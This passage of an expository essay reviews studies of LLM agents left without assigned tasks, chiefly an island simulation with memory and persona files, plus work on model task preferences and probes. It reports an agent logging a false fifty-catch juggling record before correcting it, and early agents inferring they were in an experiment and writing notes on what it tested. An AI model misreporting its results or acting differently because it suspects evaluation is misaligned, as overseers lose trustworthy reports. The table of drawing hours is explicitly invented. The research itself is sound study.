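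Agent 12's memory file, which partly explains this, contained a "verified" claim that jumping lifted the body by only about 0.02 metres, along with advice not to waste time on climbing. The claim was false, since other agents regularly jumped onto platforms. Climbing was in agent 12's goal space, because the agent could describe it well enough to warn against it. The warning might have kept the agent from considering climbing, or led it to reject the idea whenever it came up. When Cloos and colleagues later told the agent to get objects onto the Spire, it still did not climb. So the agent's taste for drawing cannot be the whole explanation, as it also lacked the skill to climb and had notes that discouraged it from learning.

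### A cancelled juggling record

In its twenty-second hour, agent 10 tried to juggle two blocks by throwing them straight up and catching each as it fell. Its program reported ten cycles without a drop. The agent recorded the achievement, built a "Juggler's Monument", and then ran fifty cycles to see whether anything would go wrong. The program reported fifty successes in 2.4 seconds.

A throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall, so most of the catches could not have been real. The agent worked out that it had been grabbing each block again within about 80 milliseconds of letting go, and that only the first cycle was real. It added a 1.4-second pause between cycles and failed on the second cycle, then lengthened the pause to 2.4 seconds and completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds. It was not allowed to delete entries from its event log, so it added one that cancelled the earlier record.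 It also rewrote its notes on how to juggle.

Nobody had asked the agent to juggle or checked its results, and a program that only maximised its count of catches would have kept the record of fifty. The agent revised its achievement test, the rule for what counts as a catch, but not any view about whether juggling was worth an hour of its time. Its wish for an honest record also came partly from Cloos and colleagues, who had supplied a template for the memory file with instructions to separate what it had verified from what it suspected and to correct disproved beliefs immediately. The template doesn't mention juggling, so the agent still had to discover the mistake and devise a stricter test itself, but it did so to meet a standard it had been given at the start.

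### What the agents learned, and what the tests measured

After the thirty hours, Cloos and colleagues assigned all thirteen agents four goals, with an hour for each, and compared them with thirteen agents whose memory files were blank. Both groups used the same model, so any difference had to come from the files.

One goal was to build as many five-block towers as possible. The island has enough cubes for only two, but throwing the rock hard enough creates more cubes. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two towers, compared with two of the inexperienced ones. The experienced agents also got an average of 10.3 objects onto the Spire, compared with 3.5 for the inexperienced agents. More than half of the inexperienced agents failed to throw a block onto the Spire from below, compared with only three experienced agents. The two groups did about equally well at building a single tall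 tower.

Editing the files confirmed that they contained the agents' skills. When the team erased every mention of the rock trick from agent 2's files, its average fell from six towers to two, and its scores on the other goals did not change. Agent 7 built taller towers after the team removed a false note that it should stack blocks by throwing them. Six agents also discovered that a block flies much higher if the agent throws it in mid-jump. The designers did not know that their simulator allowed this, because an AI coding tool had added the rule when it wrote the code.

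These results are good evidence that undirected activity can teach an agent something useful. They are weaker evidence about how the agent selects its activities, because the experimenters assigned the goal in every test. Erasing the note about the rock trick showed that agent 2 needed it to build more towers. To find out whether the note also affected what agent 2 chose to build, the team would have had to leave the edited agent alone on the island again and observe what it did.

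### The file that says the agent is curious

The agents had no assigned objective but were given a persona. A file called SOUL.md described each agent as naturally curious and easily bored, with a love of exploring and learning new things. The main prompt instructed the agent to embody this persona. The agents could rewrite their beliefs and techniques, but SOUL.md ended with an instruction not to modify it.

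Files of this kind are common. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces a default version that opens with the same line as Eko's, about the agent "becoming someone". The default version includes an instruction to be genuinely helpful and permission to find things amusing or boring. Eko's version leaves out helpfulness and adds curiosity. An agent that followed its file would have a reason to drop an activity once it became repetitive, as it would under a novelty formula. In that case, the designers would have written the selection criterion in English and the agent would be applying it.

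Cloos and colleagues tested this by running five more Opus agents without the persona file. They also cut their additions to the main prompt to little more than where to find the workspace and the world's instructions. They found no clear difference in the range of activities recorded in the agents' memory files, so the persona file does not seem to explain why the agents were active or did varied things.

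The result is limited because five agents is a small sample and the team counted activities from a fixed list. If the persona changed how long agents stuck with an activity, or why they gave it up, the count would probably miss it. The team also kept the memory templates and the automatic message about doing whatever the agent wanted. The experiment shows that the written criterion was largely redundant for these activities, but the model may have acquired a similar one in training, and removing the description of curiosity from the prompt would not remove that.

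Changing the model made a much bigger difference. The team gave the full persona file to five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6, and both groups did far fewer kinds of things. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents recorded laying a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their files. Telling an agent it is curious is evidently not enough to make it behave like the Opus agents. However, each model ran inside its own company's coding program, so the programs may account for some of the difference.

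The Claude models also differed from one another. When a language model scored episodes of play on four measures, Opus 4.7's total on each was about five times that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. A weaker model may have the same interests but fail at more of what it tries, so this does not show that the two models have different standards.

The agents may also have chosen activities that they expected an audience to find interesting. In early runs, before the team blocked their access to other files on the computer, some agents worked out that they were in an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing.

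### When free agents write calculators or do nothing

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave Qwen3-4B, a small model with four billion parameters, tools for reading and writing files. They told it to be curious and to propose a task whenever the user did not supply one. Over several runs without user-supplied tasks, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs for recognising square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that these are common exercises in such models' training data.

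The model's goal space was much larger than this list suggests, since it reliably carried out long, detailed instructions for other tasks. But it proposed or preferred only a narrow range of goals, and both the prompt and the memory file affected that range. The agent explored its environment only when the prompt encouraged it to, and even then it often got stuck reading the same files. If it did not record that it had finished a task, it proposed the same task again in the next run. Its tasks were most varied when it was prompted to store each task with the action it took and the outcome. When a user asked for more novelty, it complied in the next run but soon lost the request because it had not written it down.

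Because the prompt asked for tasks, this design cannot show whether the agent would have set itself any unprompted. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, came closer to testing that. He told six models that they had no external task and could do what they wanted, and ran each one three times. Each run had ten cycles, and the agent could store memories and message a human operator, but had no world to act in. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, such as a new algorithm based on the behaviour of ants. All three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 became philosophical enquiries about the agent's own nature. Grok 4 produced a project in one run, philosophy in another and experiments on its own creativity in the third.

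The differences between models are probably real, and they suggest that each model has its own tendencies. The consistency within each model is weaker evidence, because Szeider set the randomness of the models' word choice close to zero, which makes repeated runs more alike. The prompt also told the agents a good deal about their strange existence in cycles and gave them little else to think about. Szeider attributes the patterns mainly to training on human writing and does not take them as signs of self-awareness.

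In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models the files of an imaginary public service, such as a hospital's staffing tables or a city's budget proposals, and prompts such as "Do what you want." The files contained problems that an attentive worker could find and fix, including overdue reviews and gaps in the records. In 1,800 runs of up to 50 turns, the agents read the records 97% of the time but wrote something or set themselves a task in only 19% of runs. When the prompt asked for a short summary of the files, they produced something in 86% of runs.

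Gemma-3-12B never produced anything, while Apertus-8B produced something in 90% of its runs, although most of its files were boilerplate. Agents that produced nothing had sometimes noticed what needed doing. Among nine of the models, 72% of the open-ended runs mentioned at least one of the problems in the files, but only about 4% worked on one. These agents could describe a problem without adopting the goal of fixing it.

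In about a third of all the open-ended runs, the agent said that it needed an instruction, and it had no way to ask for one. A model that has learned to wait for permission may rate a repair highly and still not start it, so its inaction doesn't show that it rated the goal as worthless. The arm pursues whatever goal it draws, without waiting for permission. A language-model agent can have one standard for which goals are worthwhile and another for when it may act on them, and Kozachek and Srivastava could observe only the combined result.

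These findings do not contradict the island study, because most of the models tested were small or fairly old, and reading hospital rosters for 50 turns is unlike spending thirty hours with a body and a set of blocks. They do show that not every language model would be active in the way seen on the island once people stopped giving it tasks.

### Letting models choose between offered tasks

In free runs, an activity may be rare because the model seldom proposes it or because the model rates it poorly, and behaviour alone doesn't show which. An experimenter can avoid this problem by proposing the activities to the model. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) did this thousands of times in *AI Revealed Preferences*, offering twenty models pairs of tasks and making them start on whichever they chose.

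In one experiment, models could choose to do either a set number of items or twice as many. They chose the smaller number more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work of the same length, such as inventing metaphors. The gap was larger in more capable models. Since companies train these models to do tedious work for people, Wang and colleagues doubt that anyone intended this preference.

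Another experiment tested whether models prefer the topics they write about when free. The team let models write whatever they liked, then constructed questions that would elicit similar writing. The models almost always preferred these questions to real ones that people had posted online. If the models wrote about these topics only because they came up easily, there would be no particular reason to prefer them over an alternative. The result therefore suggests that the models rate these topics highly as well as proposing them often. But the preferred questions were synthetic, and the models also favoured well-written questions in general, which may account for part of the effect.

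The free sessions also show that what an agent chooses to do depends heavily on the tools it has. When twenty models wrote twenty essays each, a language model labelled 84% of the essays "contemplative", and the most common themes were memory and attention. When the models had a computer and web access instead, their activities differed. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

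Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have "private" preferences, roughly as individual people do, because many of the preferences serve no aim of the companies that trained them. This is a reason to deny that the preferences are the designers' aims, but only a weak reason to call them the models' own. If a factory fault made the robot arm avoid the left side of the table, that would serve nobody's aim either, yet the arm would have no more control over it than over the formula its engineer wrote. The team also had no access to the models from before their final stages of training, so it could not tell which stage produced which preference.

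### A rating inside the network

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a model's ratings of tasks inside its network. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between many pairs of tasks and gave each task a score that fitted the model's choices. Then they trained a probe to predict the scores from the network's internal activity. On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87, where 1 would be perfect.

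A probe might detect only the topic of a task, so the team also tested whether the direction the probe had found in the network's activity affected the model's choices. They added that direction while the network processed one task and subtracted it while the network processed the other. The chance that the model chose a given task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on which task they favoured and how strongly. This is much better evidence of a selection criterion than any record of behaviour, because changing the apparent rating changed the choice.

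The team then used prompts to give the model other personas. The probe rated harmful tasks below harmless ones under the model's ordinary assistant persona, but above them under an evil persona. The same direction controlled the model's choices under each persona they tried. It seems that the network supplies a common scale for rating tasks and that the persona helps determine where each task falls on it. If so, it would be misleading to ask whether the criterion is in the model or in the prompt. Gilg and colleagues also looked for a set of preferences underneath all the personas and found no clear sign of one.

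This is still only part of a mechanism. The experimenters proposed every task, so the probe cannot explain why an agent left alone would come up with juggling or a sailboat. Other directions in the network also predicted the choices. In a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicted choices even better, but pushing along its direction did not control them.

### Varying persona, memory and model separately

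None of these studies can show how much of an agent's free activity comes from its persona, its memory or its model, because none varied all three separately while the agent chose what to do. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), one of two that came close, describes a society of fifty agents without goals and a separate world with an extra agent that had a strongly authoritarian persona. An ordinary agent given the authoritarian agent's memories scored between the two on a personality test, as did the authoritarian agent given an ordinary agent's memories.

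Szeider instead gave each of his eighteen finished histories to all six models and asked each model to rate its own conscious experience from 1 to 10. Grok rated itself 1.0 on average after its own histories and 9.3 after those of Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 rated itself only 3.7 after the same Sonnet histories. The ratings depended on both the history and the model, and the effect of a history varied by model. But these experiments measured answers to questions, and an agent may describe itself differently without choosing different goals.

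An experiment on the island could measure the goals directly. It might combine two personas (the curious one and one that describes the agent as placid and fond of routine), two sets of memory files (from agent 10, the juggler, and agent 12, which drew figures) and two models (Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both inside the same coding program). Ten ten-hour runs for each of the eight combinations would take 800 hours, fewer than the roughly 1,100 hours of undirected runs by Cloos and colleagues. The invented results below give the average number of hours, out of ten, in which an agent lays a figure on the ground.

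| Model and persona | Agent 10's memory | Agent 12's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, curious | 3 | 8 |
| Opus 4.7, placid | 2 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5, curious | 1 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5, placid | 0 | 5 |

In every row, agent 12's memory adds five hours of drawing. Switching from GPT-5.5 to Opus adds two, and switching from the placid persona to the curious one adds one. With these numbers, memory would matter most and the three effects would add up. In real results, the effect of memory might depend on the model. For example, agent 12's memory might add five hours for Opus and nothing for GPT-5.5.

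The experimenter would need further tests within each combination to learn which component each influence acts on. She could order an agent to climb, which would show whether it can represent and attempt that goal. She could also have one agent list ten things to do and another choose from the list. If an agent never lists climbing but chooses it from another agent's list, its sampler is the obstacle. If it lists climbing but never chooses it, the criterion is the more likely obstacle, although the agent may also believe it would fail. Asking for a list gives the agent a small task, so she should check that agents that make lists still behave much like agents that don't.

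The memory files need special care because they mix facts with tastes. Agent 12's files held both a false claim about jumping and a long record of drawings, and either could keep a new agent on the ground. The experimenter could delete the claim in some runs and the record in others. She should restore the original files every hour, because agents keep adding to them and the memories would soon reflect the new persona and model. She should also confirm that each agent is still following its persona. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) investigates an agent named Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, that stopped speaking as Paul but still remembered having spoken as him.

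Even clean results would not settle the question of ownership, and the memory swap makes it harder. Suppose a new Opus agent receives agent 12's files and persona and continues to draw butterflies and sailboats. Under a history test, the taste for drawing might belong to agent 12 rather than the new agent, as with the copied robot arm. But agent 12 also starts every hour with an empty conversation and learns from its files what it has been doing. At the start of the next hour, both agents have the same model and files and face the same island.
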